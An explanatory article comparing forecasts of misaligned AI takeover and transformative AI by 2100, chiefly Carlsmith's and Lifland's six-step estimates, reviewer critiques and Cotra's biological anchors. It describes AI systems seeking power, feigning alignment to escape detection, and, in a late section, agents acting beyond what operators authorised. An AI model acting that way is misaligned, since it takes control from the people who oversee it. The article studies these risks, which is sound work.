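# Probability estimates for misaligned AI takeover and for transformative AI by 2100

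## The two questions and the kinds of number given in answer

Researchers and forecasters have published probabilities for two events occurring before 2100. One is misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently take control of the future from humanity while pursuing goals their makers did not intend. The other is the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Neither event has happened before, so nobody can calculate its probability from past frequencies. Each estimate is a person's or group's judgement based on arguments. Two people may give different numbers because they disagree about AI, or only because they answered slightly different questions.

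Eli Lifland's *My take on What We Owe the Future* (September 2022) reviews a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, whose figures for both events Lifland thought too low. Lifland, who helped found the forecasting group Samotsvety, put misaligned takeover this century at 35% and TAI by 2100 at about 80%. These are point estimates, or single best guesses. He added that after more reflection and discussion he could imagine ending up anywhere from 10% to 90% on takeover and from 60% to 90% on TAI.

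### Takeover, extinction and existential catastrophe

A takeover is a change in who holds power, and it could happen without human extinction. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) describes a full-blown takeover as "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems", which allows for a bloodless one. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes that a system could gain much of its power peacefully, by providing goods and services that people want.

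An AI takeover could happen without anyone dying. Suppose that AI systems come to run most of the world's factories, banks and armed forces, that their goals differ from the ones their makers meant to give them, and that one day they stop accepting instructions. They leave people alone, and people still have food, medicine and perhaps rising incomes, but they can never again change the direction of civilisation by vote, strike or invention. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) classes this outcome as permanent human disempowerment, separate from extinction, and allows that people may survive and prosper materially.

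Suppose instead that a terrorist group asks an AI model to design a virus, and the virus kills half the world's population. The survivors still control their governments and machines, and they rebuild over generations. AI has helped to cause the worst disaster in history, but this is not a takeover, because the model did what its users told it to do and humans stayed in charge.

The third term, existential catastrophe, covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of the related term, existential risk: "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Carlsmith follows Ord loosely and counts any event that drastically lowers the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. The virus would probably not qualify, because the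 survivors recover. The bloodless takeover probably would, though a person who expects AI rulers to build a good future could disagree. Carlsmith assigns a 95% probability to the claim that permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe.

An existential catastrophe from AI can also happen without an AI takeover. A dictator with perfectly loyal AI systems might permanently entrench a terrible regime, but Carlsmith's estimate excludes such cases because no misaligned system seeks power in them. He also stresses that he means disempowerment people did not choose, so it would not count if humanity knowingly chose to share power with AI systems.

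People disagree about how often takeover would mean extinction. Lifland was 90% confident that more than nine in ten misaligned takeovers would either kill everyone or have practically the same effect. A post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, predicts that large fractions of people would die but that literal extinction is unlikely. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Lifland's "practically the same effect" includes worlds where people survive with their potential destroyed. For the same reason, his 35% is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

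### The AI that the questions are about

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the rough definition, a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution or larger, and then a more detailed one that AI could meet in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
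- It could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It could itself be the main driver of the transition, as surveillance systems or autonomous weapons might.

Karnofsky conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other and that both leave room for judgement. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four published definitions of TAI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous.

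"Transformative AI" means a bigger change than the phrase suggests to most people. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser complained that readers kept taking it to mean the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment over recorded history, and they changed far more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. He did not necessarily expect the full impact to have arrived by the forecast date, but thought it might be more or less locked in by then.

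Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work. Karnofsky intended TAI to be a mostly less demanding concept, since a system that only generated hypotheses and designed experiments might transform the world while lacking many human abilities. Definitions of AGI vary in practice, so each estimate needs its own definition beside it. When the FTX Foundation, a charitable funder, asked Samotsvety about AGI, it meant AI that drives a transformation as profound as the one cheap, complete substitutes for human labour would bring. That definition is close to TAI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys expert panels, has instead used a test that compares AI with skilled professionals in each occupation, with a limit on cost.

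Carlsmith needed a narrower term, because a machine can transform the economy without being able to overpower anyone. His APS systems have advanced capability (they beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as research, strategy, engineering or persuasion), agentic planning (they make and carry out plans toward objectives) and strategic awareness (they model the effects of gaining power over humans fairly accurately). A collection of specialised tools that tripled the pace of science might be TAI without being APS-AI. Lifland thought the difference had little effect on dates, and used 80% as the probability that each would arrive by 2100.

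### Credences, odds and conditional probabilities

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability. Someone with an 80% credence in TAI by 2100 thinks it is as likely as drawing a red ball at random from an urn with 80 red balls and 20 white ones. A credence reflects the information a person has, so two reasonable people can hold different credences in the same claim.

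Estimates also differ in whether they take other people's beliefs into account. Lifland distinguishes an independent impression, what a person concludes from the arguments alone, from an all-things-considered view, which also adjusts for what others believe. He labelled his 35% an independent impression, and stayed at 35% for the time being after noting that many people he respected were lower and some substantially higher. In a footnote, he admitted that the two are hard to separate when beliefs have formed over years of conversation.

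Odds express the same belief as a ratio, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

Lifland's 80% is equivalent to odds of 4:1 in favour, and his 35% to odds of 7:13, or about 0.54. Odds are useful near 0% and 100%, where large differences are hard to see in percentages. A change from 98% to 99.5% is only 1.5 percentage points, but it raises the odds about fourfold, from 49:1 to 199:1.

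A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the probability of A given that B is true. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). It is easy to misquote a forecast by leaving out its condition. *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, which Lifland compiled, gives a 25% probability of misaligned takeover by 2100 and a 38% probability of existential catastrophe from AI. The 38% is conditional on someone developing AGI by 2070 and covers AI catastrophes of every kind, so the two figures are compatible.

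### How the two questions fit together

A takeover by 2100 requires that AI capable of takeover exist by 2100. The first event therefore cannot be more probable than the second, and the probability of takeover splits into two factors:

P(takeover by 2100) = P(capable AI by 2100) × P(takeover by 2100 | capable AI by 2100)

Someone who gave 35% to takeover and 30% to capable AI would have contradicted themselves. Lifland's figures pass this test, and dividing one by the other recovers a number he did not state as a headline: 35% over 80% is about 44%, his implied probability of takeover given that the AI arrives. (Strictly, his 35% covers takeovers that are also existential catastrophes, since he multiplied in Carlsmith's 95% as a last step. Without that step it would be nearly 37%.)

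Carlsmith originally estimated a takeover risk of about 5% by 2070 and a 65% chance that APS systems would be possible and affordable by then, which implies a risk of roughly 8% given such systems. Lifland's corresponding figures for 2100 are 35%, 80% and 44%. The thirty-year difference in dates makes the comparison loose, but 65% and 80% are fairly close, so most of the gap between 5% and 35% comes from what the two expected to happen once such systems exist.

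*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same structure but adds a branch to the tree of outcomes. The first branch is whether TAI arrives. If it doesn't, there is no existential risk from AI. If it does, AI either takes over or does not, and an AI that takes over is either misaligned or aligned. "Takeover" in this tree therefore includes rule by benevolent AI, and the probability of misaligned takeover is the product of the probabilities at all three branches.

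The first factor in the formula is the probability of AI that could take over, and a TAI estimate is a stand-in for it. The substitution makes no difference for Lifland, who gave both the same probability. But a forecaster who expected the transformation to come from narrow scientific tools would need a lower figure for AI able to seize power. Dividing their takeover estimate by their TAI estimate would make their conditional estimate look too small.

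### "Barring an earlier catastrophe"

Lifland's 80% is his probability of TAI by 2100 "barring pre-TAI catastrophe", so it covers only futures in which no nuclear war, pandemic or other disaster stops AI development first. In a footnote, he extends the assumption to his takeover figure, partly for simplicity and partly because people often do the same when they estimate risks other than AI.

The clause makes both estimates higher than they would otherwise be. If such a disaster has probability c of coming first, and if it rules out TAI for the rest of the century, the unconditional probability of TAI is 80% × (1 − c), which is 76% when c is 5% and 72% when c is 10%. The probability of takeover falls in the same proportion, from 35% to about 33% or 32%. Because both estimates include the clause, the 44% ratio above is the same as it would be without it. Dividing a takeover estimate that includes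 the clause by a TAI estimate that doesn't would give too high a figure.

The clause doesn't cover a worldwide ban on AI that held until 2100, because such a ban would not be a catastrophe. Futures with such a ban therefore stay in the calculation and are part of Lifland's remaining 20%.

Samotsvety's survey can't be used to work out c. The group gave 81% to TAI by 2100 with the clause and 73% to AGI by 2100 without it. Dividing 73 by 81 would suggest about a 10% chance of a prior catastrophe, but the second question used the FTX Foundation's definition of AGI, and nobody can tell how much of the eight-point gap comes from that change.

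### Four things called a range

Lifland's 10% to 90% is a range on reflection, meaning the interval in which he thought his estimate might end up after more thought and discussion. He attached no probability to the range, so it is not a statistical confidence interval, and if he had to act at once he would still act on 35%. Karnofsky made a one-sided statement of this type in 2016. He put the probability of TAI within twenty years at 10% or more. He was "fairly (not highly) confident" that a maximally thorough investigation would also yield at least 10%, and highly confident that it would yield at least 1%.

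Lifland's two ranges constrain each other because takeover requires capable AI. If more thought had lowered his TAI estimate to 60%, his takeover estimate could not have exceeded 60%, as long as he still treated TAI and APS-AI as equally likely. He could reach the top of his takeover range only if he also moved to the top of his TAI range and considered takeover almost certain once the AI exists.

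Samotsvety's takeover forecasts range from 3% to 91.5%. These endpoints are similar to Lifland's, but they are the lowest and highest answers from eleven people, so they measure disagreement between forecasters rather than any one forecaster's uncertainty. Each of the eleven could have been confident in their own number. If all eleven had answered 35%, there would be no spread, even if each felt as unsure as Lifland did. The endpoints also depend on who took part, because adding a forecaster can widen the range but cannot narrow it.

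An interval for a date gives a range of years in which something might happen. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters (people with top accuracy records on short-range questions) when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because those dates are conditional, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (80% × 50%) rather than 50%. This figure is approximate because it multiplies the medians of two different answers. A forecaster can be very unsure which decade AGI will arrive in and still be nearly certain that it will arrive before 2100.

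The last kind comes from running a model with different inputs. Carlsmith reached his 5% by multiplying the probabilities of six premises. When he tried low-end and high-end values for the premises, the result varied between about 1% and about 40%. Drawing the inputs at random from distributions narrowed the range somewhat, though he warned that this failed to capture some of the correlations between premises. This kind of calculation shows how sensitive the answer is to its inputs, but not whether the six premises were the right ones to multiply. In the same footnote, Carlsmith reported that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were salient to him. This range is more like Lifland's range on reflection, except that Carlsmith was reporting changes he had already noticed in his estimate, while Lifland was guessing how his own might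 change.

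## Estimating takeover by multiplying six conditional steps

Carlsmith's six premises form a chain, and each one assumes that the earlier ones are true. The probability that all six hold is therefore one ordinary probability multiplied by five conditional ones:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

The multiplication rule is exact, but the estimate can still be wrong if people put in bad numbers, or if a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Carlsmith published his numbers in April 2021. He set the deadline at 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the outcome.

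### What each step claims

The first step, timelines, is that people will be able to build APS systems at an affordable cost by 2070. Carlsmith gave this a 65% probability, based on Open Philanthropy's research into AI progress and on expert opinion. The step requires only that someone could build such systems, not that anyone does.

Carlsmith gave 80% to the second step, that people will have strong incentives to build such systems. Planning and an understanding of the wider world seem useful for many tasks that people want done. They might also emerge as by-products of making AI more sophisticated, or come with the cheapest available way of building a capable system. He compared this last case to a furniture market where customers want tables and manufacturers can only make flammable ones. The manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though every customer would prefer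 a fireproof one. The other 20% covers futures in which collections of specialised tools do nearly all the work.

The third step concerns the difficulty of alignment. Carlsmith calls a system "practically PS-aligned" (PS stands for power-seeking) if it does not seek power in unintended ways in any situation it actually meets. The claim is that these systems will be much harder to build than systems that would seek power in such ways but still look attractive to deploy. This could be false even if alignment is hard, provided developers can easily recognise the dangerous systems and decline to release them.

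Carlsmith gave this step 40%. He expected full alignment to be very difficult because developers who use machine learning select systems for their measured behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. But he thought that strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems. A system could pretend to be aligned, but it would need to care about what happened after its release, gain enough from being released, and escape detection by people looking for deception.

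The fourth step is that some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gave this step 65% because he thought that if dangerous systems are tempting to deploy, some of the less careful companies or governments will deploy them and put pressure on the rest to follow. His main reason for doubt was that he expected smaller accidents first, which he called warning shots, and this step happens only if people fail to respond to them adequately.

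In the fifth step, the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone. Carlsmith gave this 40%, because there is a large difference between a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of all human control. After a trillion-dollar disaster, governments might ban some systems or sign treaties, and he pointed out that nuclear accidents had led countries like the United States to cut back on nuclear power. Correction could fail if AI capabilities rose very quickly, or if safe systems cost more or performed worse than dangerous ones, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. He gave the sixth step, that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, the 95% already mentioned.

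The six numbers multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for takeovers that do not fit all the premises, such as one by a power-seeking system built out of scientific curiosity. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. He gave no new numbers for the individual steps, but raising both of his 40% estimates to 57% would bring the product above 10%.

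### Lifland's numbers for 2100

Lifland used the same steps with a deadline of 2100. His 80% for timelines is his probability of TAI by that date. He gave the incentives step 85% because the AI systems closest to APS had so far been the most effective, and he expected that advantage to grow. He also liked an argument by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, that the usefulness of APS systems was easy to predict. Kokotajlo compared the question to whether computers would have some military use, which was obvious by 1960, and contrasted it with whether battleships would beat aircraft carriers, which had once been hard to predict.

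Lifland based his 75% for alignment difficulty on a general worry about controlling an agent much more capable than oneself. He compared the problem to that of a child who has to hire an adult to run a company. His biggest hope was that weaker AI systems would help researchers align stronger ones, though he was unsure how much they would help.

He put the probability of high-impact failures at 90%. He reasoned that if one misaligned system is in use and has not already taken over, there will probably be many, because whatever made the first hard to align will affect the others too. He also expected these systems to become more capable over time.

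Lifland gave disempowerment 80%, twice Carlsmith's figure. He thought only a narrow range of ability would let a system do a trillion dollars of damage but not disempower humanity. He took this point from another reviewer, Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, at the time. The remaining 20% covers a warning shot big enough to change people's behaviour and the possibility that killing everyone is very hard.

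Lifland agreed with Carlsmith's 95% for the last step, since there are many possible sets of values and he thought most of them would produce a future that humans would consider almost worthless. Altogether:

0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.349

The probabilities of the first three steps multiply to 51%. The fourth lowers the product to 46%, the fifth to 37% and the last to 35%.

When Lifland published the review on 1 September 2022, he gave the product as 44%. Five days later a commenter, Finngoeslong, multiplied the six numbers and got 35%. Lifland replied that he had missed the 0.8. Two steps have that value, and leaving out either gives 43.6%. He had also lowered the 44% to 40% to allow for other people's views, but after the correction he used 35% for both the product and his adjusted estimate. Another commenter, Linch, found it embarrassing that the post had drawn about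 30 comments before anyone caught the mistake.

Lifland thought the correction changed very little about his argument that MacAskill's 3% was too low. That is fair, but the error also shows how unsure he was of the total, since it was off by nine percentage points and had not struck him as wrong.

### How much each step matters

If the probability of one step changes and the others stay fixed, the overall probability changes in the same proportion. The last column of this table shows the result of replacing one of Lifland's answers at a time with Carlsmith's.

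| Step | Carlsmith, by 2070 | Lifland, by 2100 | Lifland's total with Carlsmith's answer to this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 28% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 33% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 19% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 17% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 35% |
| Product | 5.1% | 34.9% | |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for most of the difference between Lifland's estimate and Carlsmith's. With Carlsmith's probabilities for those two steps, Lifland's total would be about 9%. Lifland's estimate was 30% even with Carlsmith's deadline of 2070 and the same 65% probability for the timelines step.

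Changing one of Lifland's answers can lower his total much more than it can raise it. Complete certainty that alignment is difficult would raise the total only to 47%, whereas dividing any one of his answers by ten would cut it to 3.5%. One strong argument against a single step is therefore enough to bring the estimate down, but pushing it well above 50% requires raising several steps at once.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

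Open Philanthropy asked several outside readers to review the draft. Carlsmith (2021) published the reviews whose writers consented, with some of his replies, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Open Philanthropy used a form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, to ask reviewers for rough probabilities for loosely defined claims, on the grounds that even rough numbers are better than words like "plausible".

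The reviewers' overall estimates for 2070 range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. This table shows eight of the reviewers who estimated each step separately, including philosophers (Levinstein, Tarsney, Wallace and Thorstad) and people who work on AI (Kokotajlo, Nanda and Garfinkel).

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
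|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
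| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo and Garfinkel nearly agree about incentives. They differ most on alignment difficulty, where Kokotajlo's estimate is five times Garfinkel's. Kokotajlo's estimate is also about three times Garfinkel's for disempowerment and two and a half times for timelines. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. Kokotajlo expected alignment to be difficult, doubted that useful warning shots would come in time, and was pessimistic about how well society would respond to them.

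People can reach similar totals for very different reasons. Wallace's estimate is 2% mostly because he gave timelines only 10%. If APS systems did become feasible, his answers would imply a risk of about 17%. An anonymous software engineer also arrived at 2%, but gave timelines 90% and high-impact failures only 10%, expecting warning shots to prompt corrections. News that APS systems were about to become affordable would greatly raise Wallace's estimate but barely change the engineer's.

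Thorstad's total is tiny because he gave 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment. He wanted a stronger argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that AI agents with many different goals would seek power. His later paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to mathematical results that others had offered in support of this claim. Those challenges don't by themselves justify a figure as low as 0.1%, since the claim could be true even if no theorem establishes it.

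Soares gave an estimate at the high end in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He used a three-step version from Carlsmith's appendix, which drops the incentives step and merges the last three steps into one. He gave 85% to timelines, 95% to alignment difficulty, and 95% to a catastrophic takeover given the first two. The product is 77%, which he said seemed a bit low. Most of his hope lay in AI taking longer to arrive than he expected.

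Soares and Carlsmith disagree about how smoothly an AI system's power grows with its ability. Soares expected sharp jumps, arguing that an AI that gets 90% of the way to designing a working nanomachine does not get 90% of the machine's effect. Carlsmith answered that early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and then improved for years before one could cross the Atlantic. If AI is more like aeroplanes, there is time for damaging but correctable failures, and a 40% estimate for disempowerment is reasonable. If Soares is right, people may be unable to recover from the first serious failure.

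Some disagreements are about what the questions mean. In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel and Carlsmith argued about whether a neural network plans when it picks a move in the board game Go in a single pass, without searching through continuations. Garfinkel thought planning in a strict sense requires a system that makes better decisions when it has more time to think. Carlsmith thought it was enough for something like a simulation inside the network to help determine its output. Two reviewers with different definitions could therefore give different probabilities for APS systems even if they expected the same technology.

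Two other sets of estimates were lower than Carlsmith's revised figure. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, estimated 3% before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and later said he would give about 4%. In 2023 Carlsmith added reviews by superforecasters. Twenty-one of them first worked alone, and their median total was 0.3%. After a discussion that included other superforecasters, the median rose to 1%. Their final medians were higher than Carlsmith's 2021 figures for timelines (80%), incentives (90%) and alignment difficulty (58%), but lower for high-impact failures (25%) and especially for the permanent disempowerment of humanity (5%).

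### Whether more steps make the total too low

Soares also objected to the method, arguing that splitting a claim into many steps that must all come true tends to make its estimated probability too low. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier called this the multiple-stage fallacy. In Soares's view, one could equally apply the method to a list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive.

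Carlsmith had anticipated the problem and named three ways it could arise. First, people may be reluctant to give very high probabilities, so each added step lowers the product. Somebody who never goes above 90% cannot get past 73% with three steps or 53% with six, whatever the evidence. Second, the conclusion may be true even when a premise is false, which makes the product a lower bound. Third, people may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they treat the steps as less connected than they are.

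Ignoring how earlier steps change the probability of later ones can cause a large error. Suppose a forecaster considers it equally likely that controlling AI is hard or easy. If it is hard, each of two steps independently has a 90% chance of happening. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has an overall probability of 50%, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But if the first step happens, control is probably hard, and the probability of the second rises to 82%. The correct probability of both steps happening is therefore 50% × 82%, or 41%.

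A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post where Carlsmith announced the report, concluded that if a single cause would make several steps come true, it is better to argue about that cause directly.

Carlsmith accepted that such biases could affect his result, but he didn't think they were a reason to stop splitting claims into steps. Some events depend on many conditions, and a forecaster who estimates the overall probability directly can easily overlook them. As a check, he tried the three-step version that Soares later used, and his estimates of 65%, 35% and 20% again gave about 5%. He also restated the argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe and got about a 95% chance of avoiding it. He admitted that these checks were weak, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

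Carlsmith responded in the forum discussion to the worry that a takeover could happen even if some premises were false. He said almost any misaligned takeover would satisfy steps four to six, so the most likely exceptions were takeovers in which the incentives or alignment step failed. He did not think these made up more than about half of the risk, so including them would at most double his estimate. He also doubted that his critics would accept his answers to the individual steps and object only to multiplying them.

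The comparison with Soares supports Carlsmith on this. Both men answered the same three questions, so the number of steps cannot explain why Soares's total was 77% and Carlsmith's about 5%. Most of the difference comes from the last step, where Soares gave 95% and Carlsmith 20%.

There is some evidence that the bias is real, though. Garfinkel commented under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that his product of 0.4% had surprised him, since he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. He thought the long chain of steps might have lowered his answer even if the argument does depend on many conditions, and Carlsmith agreed that this was possible. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall, partly because of the multiple-stage problem. Most of the superforecasters who worked alone reported their product as their total, but one whose answers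 multiply to 0.4% gave a total of 15%.

These mismatches show that people's step-by-step answers can conflict with their overall judgements, but not which to trust. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter with forecasting experience said that good forecasters often break questions into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. On that view, Garfinkel's first guess was too high and the multiplication corrected it. Either way, the effect looks too small to explain the spread among reviewers. Garfinkel's guess was about five times his product, while Kokotajlo's total is about 160 times Garfinkel's.

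### Six answers between 75% and 95%

The commenter titotal criticized Lifland's estimate from the opposite side. Lifland's six answers all lay between 75% and 95%, although the questions were about very different things. This looked suspicious to titotal, who asked whether Lifland had any mathematical basis for the numbers or was "just quantifying vibes".

Lifland conceded that the pattern was a little suspicious and that forecasts like these always involve some intuition. But Carlsmith had produced the six questions by dividing a conclusion he took seriously into steps, not by sampling at random, and the steps of a plausible story should mostly be fairly probable. Lifland placed himself somewhere between Soares and Carlsmith on the multiple-stage problem. He suggested that forecasters divide up the question in several different ways and then work out why the totals differ.

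titotal then argued that related errors could just as easily make the total too high. If Lifland had doubled the true probability at every step, his answer would be 64 times too large, and the right figure would be about 0.5%. One wrong belief might be enough to affect several steps. Suppose AI turns out to be very good at many tasks but never overwhelmingly powerful. The probabilities of timelines, incentives, high-impact failures and disempowerment would then all fall together.

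Lifland agreed that errors could go in this direction, and said his earlier point was about people's reluctance to give high probabilities at each step. The two arguments are compatible. A forecaster who ignores the links between steps when answering each conditional question will get a total that is too low, but a forecaster who accounts for those links correctly can still be too pessimistic about AI at every step.

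titotal's broadest objection was that probabilities for speculative events can span many orders of magnitude. The chance that a meteor kills a particular head of state is perhaps one in a billion, and the chance that the sun rises in 2070 is almost exactly one. He would not have been surprised if the true probability for disempowerment were one in a billion, one in a thousand or nearly one, so it seemed odd that both this step and alignment difficulty should land between 75% and 85%. Lifland had a good record on questions about Covid-19 vaccines, but titotal thought those questions had a naturally limited range of sensible answers. Nobody would have predicted a vaccine in 2112. If just one of the six steps deserved 0.1%, the total could not exceed 0.1%.

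Lifland answered that the ideal probability for at least one step might well be extreme, but that people with limited time and reasoning ability should not expect to find it. Averaging the possibilities supports this reply. A person who gave equal weight to titotal's three possibilities for disempowerment would have a credence of about 33%, because the two small numbers add almost nothing. Being unsure by many orders of magnitude therefore does not justify a tiny estimate, but an estimate of 80% still requires a positive reason to think that the high answer is the likely one.

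Lifland used two reference classes, which are groups of similar cases that a forecaster uses to get a starting probability. One was encounters between more and less intelligent beings. He thought that above a certain level of intelligence, the more intelligent side usually disempowers the other, so he started with a high probability and lowered it because humans may see the danger coming. The other was long-range predictions by futurists, which by his reading had come true about 30% to 50% of the time.

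titotal proposed different comparisons. In a war, does the side with far more weapons, people and resources usually win? Do test subjects usually escape and overpower the people holding them? Has any intelligent being ever been free enough of flaws to take over the world? Each of these suggests a much lower probability. He admitted that none of them fits the case exactly, but neither does Lifland's, because no less intelligent species has ever designed the mind of the more intelligent one. He also rejected the comparison with futurists, since predicting the smartphone is a different sort of task from predicting the outcome of a war with AI.

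Lifland agreed that the choice of reference class matters a great deal and is not obvious. The choice depends on whether humans will keep their advantages in weapons, numbers and control over training once AI systems surpass them. Forecasters who disagree about disempowerment already disagree about this, so they cannot settle their disagreement by using a reference class.

### What the events of 2025 and 2026 bear on

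Observation can help where analogies no longer do, and dividing the estimate into steps makes it easier to see which number a new event should change. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside evaluators published reports of AI agents that had acted beyond what their operators authorised. These reports bear most clearly on alignment difficulty, because developers had found the systems attractive enough to use but had failed to predict or control their behaviour. They also bear on incentives, since they show developers using systems that plan and act with some independence.

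*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) separates the claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or deployment from the claim that capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. An agent that takes extra access to finish its task is a small example of the behavior in the second claim, but one that exceeds its limits because a person misconfigured them is much weaker evidence for that claim.

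The reports could raise or lower an estimate for the high-impact failures step. They make larger failures easier to imagine, but they are also the warning shots that Carlsmith expected, and his estimate for this step depended on whether people would respond to them adequately. The reports provide the least evidence about disempowerment, the step on which the superforecasters differed most from Carlsmith and Lifland, because incidents that people detected and contained don't show what would happen with systems they couldn't contain.

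## The evidence for transformative AI by 2100

Carlsmith's and Lifland's chains both begin with the probability that anyone will be able to build the necessary AI. Both drew on research at Open Philanthropy, where staff had forecast this in two very different ways. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when a developer could afford that much. Her model gave a probability of almost 80% by 2100. Tom Davidson considered only how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much effort they had put in, and how long comparable projects had taken, leaving out the state of the technology. His central estimate for AGI by 2100 was 20%.

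### Biological anchors

Cotra released her report in 2020 and warned in the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the numbers were "very much in flux". Her method became known as "biological anchors", or bio anchors, because it uses brains and evolution as reference points for how much computation transformative AI would require.

Developers train a modern AI model by having it attempt a task an enormous number of times and adjusting it after each attempt. This takes computing power, which researchers measure in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains how Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train a transformative model.

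Cotra first estimated how large a transformative model would need to be. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and she treated each synapse as roughly equivalent to one parameter, an adjustable number inside a neural network. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, less than 1% of the number of synapses in a human brain. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need to be about ten times the size of a human brain, in case software is less efficient than biology.

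The compute needed for training also depends on how long each attempt takes. A million attempts at a one-hour task take far more compute than a million attempts at a one-second task. But some long tasks can be split up. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay by repeating that step, without training on whole essays. Nobody knew whether scientific research could be split up in the same way, and the report's technical reviewers found this part the most contentious. Cotra therefore considered tasks lasting anywhere from seconds to years.

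At 2021 prices, training such a model on tasks that take days, weeks or months of thought would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra expected this cost to fall as hardware became cheaper and algorithms needed less computation for the same result, and she expected developers' budgets to rise, eventually to $1 trillion or more. The forecast date for transformative AI is the first year in which the budget covers the cost.

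Cotra was unsure which biological comparison was right, so she divided her probability among several and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the combined probability of transformative AI as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Karnofsky's summary gives over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and the same figure for 2100.

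### The evolution anchor as a lower bound

The most demanding anchor assumes that training must use as much computation as the brains of all animals in history combined. On that assumption, the model still gives about a 50% chance of TAI by 2100. Karnofsky called this very conservative, because machine learning can make progress much faster than natural selection did. He argued that even if human brains reason in some unique way, it should be possible to rediscover what makes them unique by rerunning the process that produced them. Lifland put little weight on the report as a whole, but he took the result as some evidence that 50% is a "soft lower bound".

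The anchor's median requirement was about 10⁴¹ FLOP with the methods of 2020. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve it every two years until it had fallen by a factor of 100,000, to 10³⁶. That is still roughly 10¹³ times what GPT-3 used. If budgets grew a millionfold, from several million dollars to several trillion, hardware would still have to do roughly ten million times as much computation per dollar to make the anchor affordable by 2100.

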